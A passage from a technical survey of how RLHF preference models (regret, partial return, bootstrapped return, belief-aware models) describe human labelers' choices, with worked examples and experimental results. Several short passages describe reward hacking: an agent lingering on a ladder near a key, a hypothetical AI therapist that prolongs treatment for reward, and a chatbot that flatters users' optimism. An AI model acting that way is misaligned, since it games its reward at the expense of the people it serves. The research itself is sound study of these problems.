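Their experiment is a better reply. They designed the delivery task so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to work out the best route from most positions, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return did. However, they had taught the participants the rules and rewards beforehand and discarded the data of those who misunderstood, so the remaining participants knew the task better than a beginner would know a game between chess grandmasters.

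The logistic noise can account for some ignorance, since it allows for frequent mistakes when two segments are nearly equal, but not for a consistent error. A beginner at chess may reliably prefer the move that captures a queen to the quiet move that wins the game, and an algorithm that assumes preferences reflect regret will treat capturing the queen as the better decision.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that labelers who don't know the optimal policy can't meaningfully estimate how far a segment falls short of it. In their model, labelers only have to estimate how well the policy they are watching will do if it continues unchanged, and the estimate can be somewhat wrong. Their example is an agent that moves towards a goal in one segment and away from it in another, with the same average distance from the goal in both. The forecast explains why people prefer the first segment,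 but so does regret, so the example doesn't favor either explanation. Still, forecasting from what one has just watched seems easier than working out the best possible behavior.

Another problem is that state values depend on how heavily the labeler discounts later rewards. The formula assumes a constant discount factor per step, but Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people don't usually discount this way. They leave discounting out of most of their work and describe their advice on it as speculative.

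Knox and colleagues suspect that when luck affects the outcome, people can judge either the decisions or the outcome, and that training or how the question is asked can influence which they judge. Their human data can't settle this because the delivery task involved no chance.

One experiment used simulated labelers in small grids to test how much the basis of their judgments matters. Some cells ended the episode with a gamble, with equal odds of a win or a loss, and one safe cell gave a reward of 50. When a win was worth 1,000 and a loss cost 50, learning from a labeler who judged by regret produced a near-optimal policy in all ten grids, while learning from one who added up rewards never did. When a win was worth 100 and a loss cost 1, both succeeded every time. The labelers were programmed to follow these formulas, so the results show what an agent can learn from each kind of choice, but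 not which kind people make.

Another simulation by Knox and colleagues is less favourable to regret. In 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, they simulated choices with one model and learned from them with the other. Learning did worse when it assumed regret and the choices came from partial return than in the opposite case. They infer that learning with the regret model may be more sensitive to labelers who deviate from it. This doesn't worry them, because people don't appear to choose by partial return. But people who deviate from regret in some other way, which the simulation didn't cover, could still reduce the quality of what is learned.

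### Solving the task again and again

The regret model also takes a lot of computation to use, because changing a candidate reward can change the optimal policy and its state values.

Suppose the computer raises the reward for bumping into the corridor wall from −1 to +1. The best plan is now to stay in A and bump into the wall forever, so stepping right from B to the goal has become a mistake, although the reward for that step hasn't changed. The computer has to solve the task again to detect this. Knox and colleagues trained their regret model for 5,000 passes through the data, so an exact calculation would have required solving the task at least 5,000 times.

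They avoid this with successor features, a technique André Barreto and colleagues described in 2016. It requires a linear reward function, which counts the features of each step, multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results. The delivery task has six features, including coins, roadblocks and arrival at the destination, so learning the reward function means finding six weights.

A policy's successor features are the total amount of each feature that an agent can expect to encounter from a given state onwards if it follows that policy. They depend on the policy and the map but not on the reward weights, so once the computer has them, it can find the policy's value under any candidate reward function by multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results.

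Suppose the computer has stored two policies for getting the van from its current cell to the destination. One takes 4 steps and collects no coins, and the other takes 8 steps and collects 5. If each step subtracts 1 from the reward, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50, the policies have total rewards of 46 and 47. The computer uses the larger number, 47, as its estimate of the state value. If the next candidate reward function gives no reward for coins, the totals become 46 and 42, and the computer changes its estimate to 46 without planning a new route.

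The whole algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw a reward function at random, find an optimal policy for it, and store that policy's successor features. For the delivery task, Knox and colleagues repeated this until 300 draws in a row had produced nothing new, which left them with 70 reward functions.
2. For the current candidate weights, estimate each state value as the highest value that any stored policy achieves from that state. Estimate the action values in the same way.
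3. Subtract the estimated action values from the estimated state values to get each segment's regret, and put the regrets into the logistic formula.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, and return to step 2.

In step 2 the program actually uses a weighted average that strongly favours the highest value, because the adjustment in step 4 needs a function with a usable slope everywhere. Knox and colleagues also removed stored policies that were optimal for the true reward function, since nobody would have them in a real application.

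Estimated state values and action values can be too low but not too high, because an optimal policy does at least as well as any stored one. But regret is the difference between the two, so its error can go either way. A step that is better than anything the stored policies would do can get a negative regret, although true regret is never negative. The method therefore depends on having a varied set of stored policies, and Knox and colleagues say it is an open question which ones to include. They suggest adding policies learned from demonstrations, or occasionally solving the task for the current candidate reward function and storing the resulting policy.

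They also report that the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked during training, so they used the weights from its lowest point. They add that complex tasks may not have a convenient list of features, in which case a neural network might have to learn them. They argue that the extra computing time can still be worth it if it reduces the number of human judgments needed.

Contrastive preference learning, or CPL, which Joey Hejna and colleagues derived from the regret model in 2023, takes a different route and never calculates a state value. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) explains the idea for an agent that pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy. For such an agent, the optimal advantage can be written in terms of the optimal policy itself:

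$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here π* is the probability that the optimal policy takes the action, π_ref is the probability under the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy takes an action half the time and the optimal policy takes it 80% of the time, the action's advantage is α ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47α. The best action can have a positive advantage here because the calculation includes the penalty. The computer substitutes this expression for the advantage in the preference model and adjusts the policy until the model fits people's choices.

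Knox said in the 2023 talk that this method had scaled to robotic manipulation tasks. The method removes the need to solve the task repeatedly, but it produces only a policy, without a separate reward function. If the map changes, there are no learned rewards for planning a new route.

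## The case that choices also reflect what people expect to happen next

People who can't recognise the best behaviour in a task still expect something to happen after a clip ends, and that expectation can sway their choice even when it is wrong. Two groups of researchers have built such expectations into the preference model. Marklund and Van Roy model beliefs about the world, such as where a passage leads. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, model beliefs about the agent, such as whether it can follow a narrow road without crashing. Their formula modifies the regret model, and Knox is one of the paper's co-authors.

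### A treasure at the end of a row

Marklund and Van Roy score a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the labeler's own estimate of the reward that will follow:

$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here s_T is the state in which the segment ends, and V(s_T) is the labeler's estimate for that state. The estimate can be badly wrong, which is why V has no star. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study a similar measure, the change in expected return, which assumes that the labeler knows how the environment works and expects optimal behaviour after the segment.

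Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the robot stands in cell 2 of a row of eight cells, the treasure is in cell 8, and each step has a reward of −1. The example omits the treasure's own reward, which is the same by any route. In segment A the robot moves one cell left, to cell 1. In segment B it moves two cells right, to cell 4. The left end has a wall, but some labelers believe the row wraps around, so that a robot moving left from cell 1 would appear in cell 8.

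| Labeler's belief | V(cell 1) | V(cell 4) | Bootstrapped return of A | Bootstrapped return of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a wall | −7 | −4 | −8 | −6 |
| The row wraps around | −1 | −4 | −2 | −6 |

With the logistic formula, a labeler who knows about the wall prefers B with probability 0.88, and one who believes in the wrap-around prefers A with probability 0.98, even though both want the same thing. A labeler who added up rewards would prefer A with probability 0.73 whatever they believed, because A is shorter.

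Now suppose the computer's model includes the wall and assumes that labelers also know about it and judge by regret. Under the true rewards, A has a regret of 2 and B has a regret of 0, so the computer predicts that labelers will prefer B. When they keep choosing A, the computer can fit their choices only by changing the rewards, for example by adding a large reward at the left end. An agent trained on the resulting reward function walks away from the treasure and stays by the wall.

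A computer that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions, r and V, and can explain the same choices with a high V for cell 1. Other comparisons keep it from putting that high value into r instead. Suppose one clip shows the robot stepping from cell 2 to cell 1, and another shows it in cell 1 bumping into the wall. Both clips have a reward of −1 and end in cell 1, so V cancels and the labeler chooses at random. If bumping into the wall had a hidden reward, the labeler would prefer that clip.

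A labeler who watches the robot hit the wall may stop believing in the wrap-around. The model assumes fixed beliefs, but Marklund and Van Roy list a possible extension in which beliefs change as people watch.

### The Alignment Theorem

The aim is to learn what the labeler wants from the agent's behaviour as a whole, but people can only compare short segments of it. Marklund and Van Roy therefore distinguish two kinds of preference and connect them with two axioms. The first kind, written ⪰, ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over endless futures. The second, written ⪰∂, ranks segments.

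The first axiom says that some reward function r expresses the preferences over lotteries. Writing v(ℓ, γ) for the expected discounted return of lottery ℓ under r,

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\left[v(\ell,\gamma) - v(\ell',\gamma)\right] \ge 0$$

In effect, the labeler prefers the future with the higher average reward per step, and uses temporary gains and losses to break ties.

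The second axiom says that people rank segments by the futures they imagine after them. There is some policy π and some set of transition probabilities P such that, for all segments h and h′,

$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h')$$

The right-hand side compares a lottery that starts with h to one that starts with h′, where both then follow π in a world that obeys P. Nothing requires P to match the real world or π to match the real agent.

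Given these axioms, the Alignment Theorem has two parts:

1. Some pair (r, V) expresses the preferences over segments, meaning that the labeler prefers whichever segment has the higher bootstrapped return.
2. For any pair (r, V) that does so, r also expresses the preferences over lotteries.

The second part is the useful one, because it means r is correct even if V is based on false beliefs about how the world works.

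The axioms require that the starting state have no lasting effect on the imagined future, so that in the long run the agent spends the same share of time in each state wherever it begins. The proof subtracts the average reward of the imagined future from every step's reward, which keeps V finite although the future is endless. If the average is the same from every starting point, the subtraction shifts all rewards by one constant and leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Otherwise, the shift would depend on the starting point, and r would partly reflect the labeler's beliefs. The condition fails if a labeler thinks that a robot can fall into a pit and never get out, while other robots never fall. That seems a serious restriction, since people often care most about irreversible mistakes.

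The rest of the proof shows that the choices determine r up to its scale and a constant. It uses only segments that end in the same state, so V cancels. It then compares a segment that repeats one state-action pair many times with a segment that mixes the best and worst pairs in some proportion. Varying the proportion shows where the repeated pair's reward lies between the two extremes. This argument assumes that people have preferences over any sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones, such as a robot jumping back and forth across a grid.

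Labelers who only add up rewards pose a problem, because setting V to zero everywhere usually violates the second axiom. Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding a fictitious state that gives no reward and letting the labeler imagine that every segment leads there.

### Learning rewards and expectations together

The learning procedure is a small change to the usual one. The computer keeps two adjustable functions (tables or neural networks), one for r and one for V. It scores each segment by its bootstrapped return and fits both functions to the choices at the same time. It then throws V away and trains the agent on r. Unlike the regret method, learning r this way never requires solving the task, because the computer fits V to the choices instead of working it out from r.

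Marklund and Van Roy tested the procedure on a five-by-five grid with two simulated labelers. Both labelers wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the true reward was 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Both expected the robot to move towards the corner on 90% of steps and stay put on the rest. But one believed that the walls were solid, while the other believed that the grid wrapped around, so every corner looked valuable to the second labeler. The labelers compared pairs of three-state random walks, and the researchers made the problem harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same cell.

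The computer recovered the shared reward function from either labeler's choices. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error (the root mean squared error) to 0.1. A function that gave 0 to every cell would have an error of 0.2. That many comparisons is a lot for 25 cells, and almost three times what Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game, although a table can't generalise from one cell to another as their networks could.

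Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied V, the labeler's expectation of future reward, by 2, 4 or 8, because the expectations then outweighed the rewards in the labeler's choices. Using only pairs that end in the same cell sped learning up, and this helped more when V was larger.

### Which wrong assumptions are safe

Nobody knows for certain how labelers choose, so a learning algorithm may be based on the wrong model of their choices. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens in that case, given unlimited data. The table shows whether an agent trained on the learned reward function would pursue the labeler's goals.

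| How labelers choose | Computer assumes partial return | Computer assumes regret | Computer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with true beliefs about the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs about the world | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The last column does best because bootstrapped return includes partial return as a special case. If labelers only add up rewards, the learning algorithm can set V to zero, which leaves partial return.

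Marklund and Van Roy give a two-state example in which labelers add up rewards but the computer is programmed to treat their choices as based on regret. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 0, staying there gives a slightly negative reward, and every step in the bad state gives a reward of −1. A labeler who adds up the rewards in one-step clips therefore slightly prefers leaving. The computer treats leaving as the better decision, and the agent moves to the bad state.

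When labelers judge by bootstrapped return and the computer assumes partial return, the result depends on which pairs the labelers see. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and its clip ends in a state with a V of 1, while another action has a reward of 0.5 and its clip ends in a state with a V of −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so labelers prefer the first clip 82% of the time. If this pair comes up often enough, the computer learns a higher reward for the first action. This can happen even if the labelers' expectations are correct.

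All three methods do badly in the third row. A labeler who judges decisions, and who believes that the treasure row wraps around, regards moving left from cell 1 as an excellent decision and moving right as a mistake. A computer that assumes bootstrapped return can fit these choices perfectly by setting V to zero and storing the false judgments in r. So Marklund and Van Roy's method removes mistaken beliefs only if people judge what happened in the clip and then add a forecast, not if they judge whether each decision was wise.

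### How well reward and value come apart in practice

The computer can separate r from V only if the comparisons contain information about both. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider labelers who judge by bootstrapped return and a computer that makes the usual assumption of partial return. Every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and rewards depend only on the state. Both steps then earn the same reward, so the labelers' choices depend only on V. With unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the learned "reward function" is exactly V plus a constant. A computer that fitted r and V separately wouldn't confuse them, but it couldn't learn r either, because these comparisons contain no information about it. With longer segments, the usual method learns a mixture of r and V.

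Even a small amount of V in the mixture can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues show this with three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, and then arrives at the stepping stone.
- The stepping stone has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward M, and the agent always returns from it to the common state.

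Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the learned function is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, because labelers like seeing the agent close to the goal. Under this function, staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, while going round the loop earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

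They prove that this happens for any fixed share of V in the mixture if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With a share of 10%, their proof works for any M above 900 and any ε below 1/30. The same thing needn't happen in other tasks, because the example depends on a valuable state that is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state where the agent can linger.

Marklund and colleagues point to a video game with this structure. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and others trained an agent on human feedback to play Montezuma's Revenge, where a ladder leads towards a key that the player needs. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned function rewarded being close to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward model rewards it for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute.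 A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly. The evidence that they can be separated at all comes from simulated labelers that followed the bootstrapped formula exactly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not include this model in their experiments with people. Comparing clips that end in the same state is probably the most practical aid, but two clips of a walking robot almost never end in exactly the same position.

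Assmus and colleagues accept that labelers forecast, and try to limit the damage when the forecast is wrong. In their method, the labeler's forecasting error is multiplied by the discount factor for each step that passes before it enters, so longer segments leave less of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 5-step segment leaves 96% of the error and a 50-step segment leaves 61%. But longer segments mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time, which makes the results noisier. In their tests on a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased as they allowed more viewing time. Their labelers were programs that based the forecast on the rewards the agent went on to collect, so the tests did not include people with mistaken forecasts.

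### A road beside a cliff

Dandekar and colleagues are interested in what labelers believe the agent will be capable of after training, when its policy may differ from the one in the clips. They replace the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under an imagined policy, π_b:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\left(\alpha\left[\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)$$

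The constant α measures how consistent the labeler is, and a high value means few random choices. If π_b is an optimal policy, this model is the same as the regret model.

Their example is a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose the time saved on the short road adds 10 to the reward and a fall subtracts 1,000. An optimal driver never falls, so a labeler who judges by regret prefers the cliff road. A labeler who expects the trained car to fall on 2% of its trips there expects to lose 20 from falls and gain 10 from speed, and so prefers the long road. If that expectation is accurate, the labeler who judged by regret has taught a car that sometimes falls to take the cliff road. If a labeler instead underestimates a good driver, the car takes the long road and only loses time.

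Dandekar and colleagues then ask what labelers ought to believe. For a fixed set of comparisons, the ideal belief is the one that leads people to give labels that train the best policy any labelling could produce. If choices are unlimited and error-free and the agent can carry out any policy, labelers should assume optimal behaviour. Otherwise, they may need to assume worse behaviour. Nobody can calculate the ideal belief in practice, and Dandekar and colleagues use it only as a reference point.

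They prove a bound on the cost of departing from it. Let δ be the gap between the labeler's action value for one action in one state and the ideal one. Then

$$J(\text{trained policy}) \ge J(\text{best achievable policy}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where J is a policy's expected return. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the mistake costs at most 20. The proof assumes one-step comparisons, choices without noise, and a policy stored as a table that obeys every choice. If the labeler misjudges one action in each of several states, the largest gap takes the place of δ. (Two misjudged actions in the same state can do more harm, because overrating one and underrating the other adds up.)

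This bound is pessimistic because it allows for an agent that spends all its time in the state the labeler misjudged. A tighter bound multiplies each gap by the share of discounted time the agent spends in that state. If the share is 5%, the loss from the same mistake is at most 1. Mistaken beliefs about rare situations therefore do little harm unless the gap is very large, as with a fall from a cliff.

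### Matching beliefs to a clumsy agent

The researchers tested the idea on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent took a random action with probability ε, which the researchers controlled. Simulated labelers compared 100 random walks based on an assumed value of ε, which was sometimes wrong. The agent learned from these choices by contrastive preference learning, which fits a policy directly. The table shows its average return over 20 runs.

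| Clumsiness the labeler assumed | Agent's ε = 0 | Agent's ε = 0.1 | Agent's ε = 0.3 | Agent's ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with an ε of 0.1, which did about twice as well when the labeler assumed it would act optimally. At 0.3, an accurate belief helped only a little, and the 95% confidence intervals for the top two results overlap slightly. The returns also don't fall steadily as the belief gets worse. The results support Dandekar and colleagues when the agent is very clumsy, but assuming optimal behaviour, as the regret model does, was the best choice for the two more capable agents.

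### What a crash video does to people's choices

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people take the agent's abilities into account, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. They randomly assigned participants to watch the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, to watch it drift across lanes and crash, or to a control group that saw neither video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips and rated how strongly they preferred one clip to the other.

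Every clip showed legal driving without accidents. In each pair, the car drove the same route for the same length of time, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, it overtook a slow car in the faster clip and stayed behind it in the more cautious one. The faster driving would be more dangerous if the trained car copied it imperfectly. To encourage people to think about what the trained car would do later, the instructions said that their choices would help improve a self-driving car.

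Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The researchers randomly removed a few more to leave 46 in each group. They used only the answers that participants gave with the highest confidence, and averaged these for each person.

People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). This means that if you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

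The video clearly seems to have had an effect, but watching a crash may make people more cautious about driving in general without them forming any view of this particular car. To address this, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. People who had seen the crash gave more worried answers. This shows that the video changed their opinion of the car, but not that the opinion caused their choices. The analysis also left out more than two fifths of the participants and all the less confident answers. The researchers didn't train a car on the choices, so the study can't show whether better beliefs would have led to better driving.

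### Removing beliefs or correcting them

The two proposals overlap more than one would expect from their examples. The imagined future in the Alignment Theorem includes a policy as well as a world, so V can also reflect the labeler's low opinion of the agent. The two sides differ in how they use the labeler's beliefs.

Suppose a labeler avoids the cliff road because the car seems clumsy. With Marklund and Van Roy's method, the computer should assign that worry to V and keep only the fact that falling is very bad in the reward function. The agent then learns how often it falls and chooses a road accordingly, so it doesn't matter if the labeler was wrong about its driving. In Dandekar and colleagues' experiments, the labeler's judgment goes directly into the policy, and the labeler's belief has to be accurate because the agent has no separate reward function with which to check it.

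If the computer fits V separately, people who collect labels can let labelers use whatever expectations they have, and should focus on choosing good pairs, especially pairs that end in the same state. Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only events in the clip does no harm here. Following it means setting V to zero, and if labelers don't quite manage that, the fitted V can account for the expectations that remain.

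Dandekar and colleagues want labelers to make informed predictions about what happens after a clip ends. They suggest telling labelers about the agent's known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, although not everyone will understand technical details. They also suggest collecting labels throughout training and regularly showing labelers clips of the current policy. Those clips have to be representative, because an organisation could use the same technique to hide the agent's failures and steer the labels towards the result it wants.

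A third option is to remove the need for evaluators to predict outcomes. *RLHS* (2025) considers chatbots that give advice, where users usually rate their satisfaction before they know how the advice turned out. A chatbot trained on such ratings can do well by making people too optimistic. The paper proposes simulating what happens after the conversation and showing the result to evaluators before they give a rating. Errors in the simulation will then affect the ratings in the same way as evaluators' own prediction errors.

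## Which account predicts people's choices, and whether people can be taught to follow one

The three accounts of human choice often predict different choices between the same two clips, so experiments with people can help to decide between the accounts. In the main experiment, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards of a simple delivery game and then asked them to compare clips of it. The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate every clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the choices better.

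### A delivery van among sheep

The game takes place on a ten-by-ten grid, where a van moves one cell at a time. The episode ends when the van reaches the destination, which adds 50 to the score, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. Each step subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells hold a coin, which adds 1, and others a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The coins stay in place after the van passes, but a coin can at best cancel the loss from a step, so the van can't raise its score by driving in circles.

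The researchers gave all these amounts in US dollars and told participants that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome. Participants drove the van around practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then played two episodes on the map used in the study. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

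Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They removed 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

The clips were three steps long, which allows nearly 30 million different pairs on this map. The researchers chose many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree. For example, suppose the van is on ordinary road, ten steps from the destination. In one clip it drives three steps away from the destination and collects a coin on the last step, for a partial return of −2. In the other it drives three steps towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. A labeler who adds up rewards prefers the first clip with probability 0.73. The regrets are 5 and 0, so a labeler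 who judges by regret prefers the second clip with probability 0.99.

### Predicting the choices

Knox and colleagues gave each formula the true rewards and one adjustable number, which multiplies all the rewards and so controls how noisy the predicted choices are. They fitted this number on nine tenths of the data, measured the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until each tenth had been used as the test set. The last column of the table shows the average loss converted back into a probability.

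| Formula | Average loss | Typical probability given to the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |

Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but the gap is modest, and neither formula does much better than guessing. One reason is that a "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss whatever the formula predicts. The size of the gap also depends on the mix of pairs the researchers chose.

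A small gap can be strong evidence if it holds over many choices. If all 1,812 choices were independent, a gap this size would make the full set about 10³⁷ times as probable under regret as under partial return. They aren't independent, since each person made about 36 of them, but chance seems an unlikely explanation for the gap. It is safer to conclude that regret is the better of the two formulas than that it describes people well.

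A second test doesn't rely on the logistic formula. The regret of a clip in this game depends on its partial return and on the change in state value from its start to its end. Knox and colleagues took one set of pairs in which the first clip earned exactly $1 less than the second, and another in which it earned exactly $2 less. If people only added up rewards, the change in state value would make no difference within either set. It correlated with people's choices in both sets (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), so people were clearly responding to something besides the money earned during the clip.

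### How much the starting position counts

That test doesn't favour regret over bootstrapped return, because a labeler who adds a forecast to the partial return also responds to state values. In an appendix, Knox and colleagues fitted a more informative, flexible formula to people's choices. It scores a clip by a weighted sum of its starting state value, partial return and end state value. The accounts correspond to different weights, shown here on a scale where partial return has a weight of 1.

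| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, if people forecast optimal behaviour correctly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the end of the clip almost as much weight as the money earned during it. Both forward-looking accounts predict this, but partial return does not. The weight people gave the starting value was about halfway between the weights the two forward-looking accounts predict.

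A van that starts beside the destination, wanders about and returns to the same spot has the same bootstrapped return as a van that drives to that spot from far away, if both spend the same amount. The regret model favours the second van because the first wasted a good start. The participants did penalise a wasted start, but only about half as much as the regret model predicts.

The flexible formula had a loss of 0.55, better than regret's 0.57. But when the researchers used it to learn rewards from the choices, it never did better than regret, and neither did a version that gave no weight to the starting value. So regret may describe these people's choices slightly wrongly and still be the best formula for learning rewards from them.

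### Learning the rewards back

A preference model is meant to recover rewards, so Knox and colleagues also had a computer infer the dollar amounts from the choices alone. They then found the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much money it made under the true ones. On their scale, a policy that moves at random scores 0, an optimal policy scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

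The researchers divided the preferences into equal parts and used each formula to learn a reward function from each part. When a part contained about 180 preferences or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, although regret nearly always scored slightly higher. With parts of about 90, 36 or 18 preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the other formula did. The difference in scores was statistically significant for every size tested except the smallest (p = 0.076).

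The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same dollar amounts. The rewards learned with regret did better for some amounts of data and about the same for others. When the data was split into parts of about 90 or 360 preferences, the rewards learned with partial return failed to produce near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as those learned with regret.

These results are more favourable to partial return than the researchers' initial results, which came from the first 1,437 of the 1,812 preferences they collected. At that stage, rewards learned with the regret formula led to a score of 0.999, while rewards learned with the partial return formula led to a score of −12.7, far worse than moving at random. The researchers collected the remaining data solely to help partial return.

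The problem was that partial return can't determine a constant added to every move's reward when the clips have equal length. In the first round, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the end of an episode. If the learned reward function then makes driving earn money instead of costing it, the best plan is to avoid the destination and drive forever.

In the second round, the researchers included pairs in which one clip ended the episode earlier than the other. They took a clip that ended at the destination or a sheep, cut off its first one or two moves, and paired the shortened clip with the original. Suppose the original takes two steps on ordinary road and reaches the destination on the third, earning −1 − 1 + 50 = 48. The shortened clip contains only the last step and earns 50. Adding a constant c to the reward for every move changes the totals to 48 + 3c and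 50 + c, a difference of 2 − 2c. Because the difference depends on c, how often people prefer the shorter clip gives the computer evidence about c.

When Knox and colleagues removed only these pairs from the full data, partial return scored −12.7 again, and regret still scored 0.999. The second round also included pairs in which only one clip ended the episode, but these were evidently not enough. The remedy requires the computer to treat everything after the end of an episode as having no value. The researchers point out that labelers may not share this assumption, for example if finishing one delivery frees the van to make another.

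A defender of partial return could reasonably say that the formula worked once it had suitable data. But the designer has to know which pairs to include, and a random sample may contain too few of them.

### What one grid can't settle

The study's most serious limit is that the researchers taught people the reward function. The test required this, because nobody can calculate a clip's regret without knowing the rewards. But the study therefore measured how people turn known dollar amounts into choices. A labeler who watches a robot walk has no such amounts to consult, and may have only a vague idea of what a good step is worth.

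The teaching may also have favoured regret. Participants knew the aim was to make as much money as possible by the end, which gave them good reason to think about what happens after a clip. Christiano and colleagues gave their labelers nearly the opposite advice, to judge only the events they saw. The delivery study doesn't show how people choose under that instruction.

Filtering removed almost two thirds of the participants. It was sensible to exclude people who wrongly answered in the quiz that the goal was to collect sheep, but the participants who remained were those best able to recognise good decisions.

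The game was also small, and without chance it can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

### Changing the labelers instead of the formula

If labelers' choices don't match the formula, researchers can also try to change how labelers choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in a set of experiments first released in 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They argue that this could still be useful even if a formula described human choice perfectly, because developers might prefer people to follow another formula that is easier to compute with or needs less data.

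The experiments tested three ways of getting people to follow a given account: showing a clip's partial return or regret on the screen, training people to judge by one or the other, and rewording the question. Each experiment had a control group, and most used the delivery game.

They measured the effect by comparing the target formula's cross-entropy loss on the influenced group's choices with its loss on the control group's choices. They also counted how often a noiseless version of the formula predicted the choice correctly. The table gives these accuracies, and its last column gives the significance of the change in loss.

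| Method | Target formula | Control group | Influenced group | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | p < 0.01 |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | p < 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | p < 0.01 |
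| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Not significant |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Not significant |
| Rewording, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Not significant |
| Rewording, in a game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Not significant |

The control groups repeat the original study with new people. In all four experiments without chance, regret predicted the control group's choices better than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from pairs with equal partial returns, where adding up rewards gives no reason to prefer one clip to the other.

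The repetition doesn't help to separate regret from bootstrapped return, however, because both clips in a pair started from the same state in every experiment except the one that displayed the numbers. When the starting states match, their values cancel in the comparison. In a deterministic environment, the two accounts then make the same predictions for anyone who forecasts optimal behaviour correctly.

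### Displaying the number

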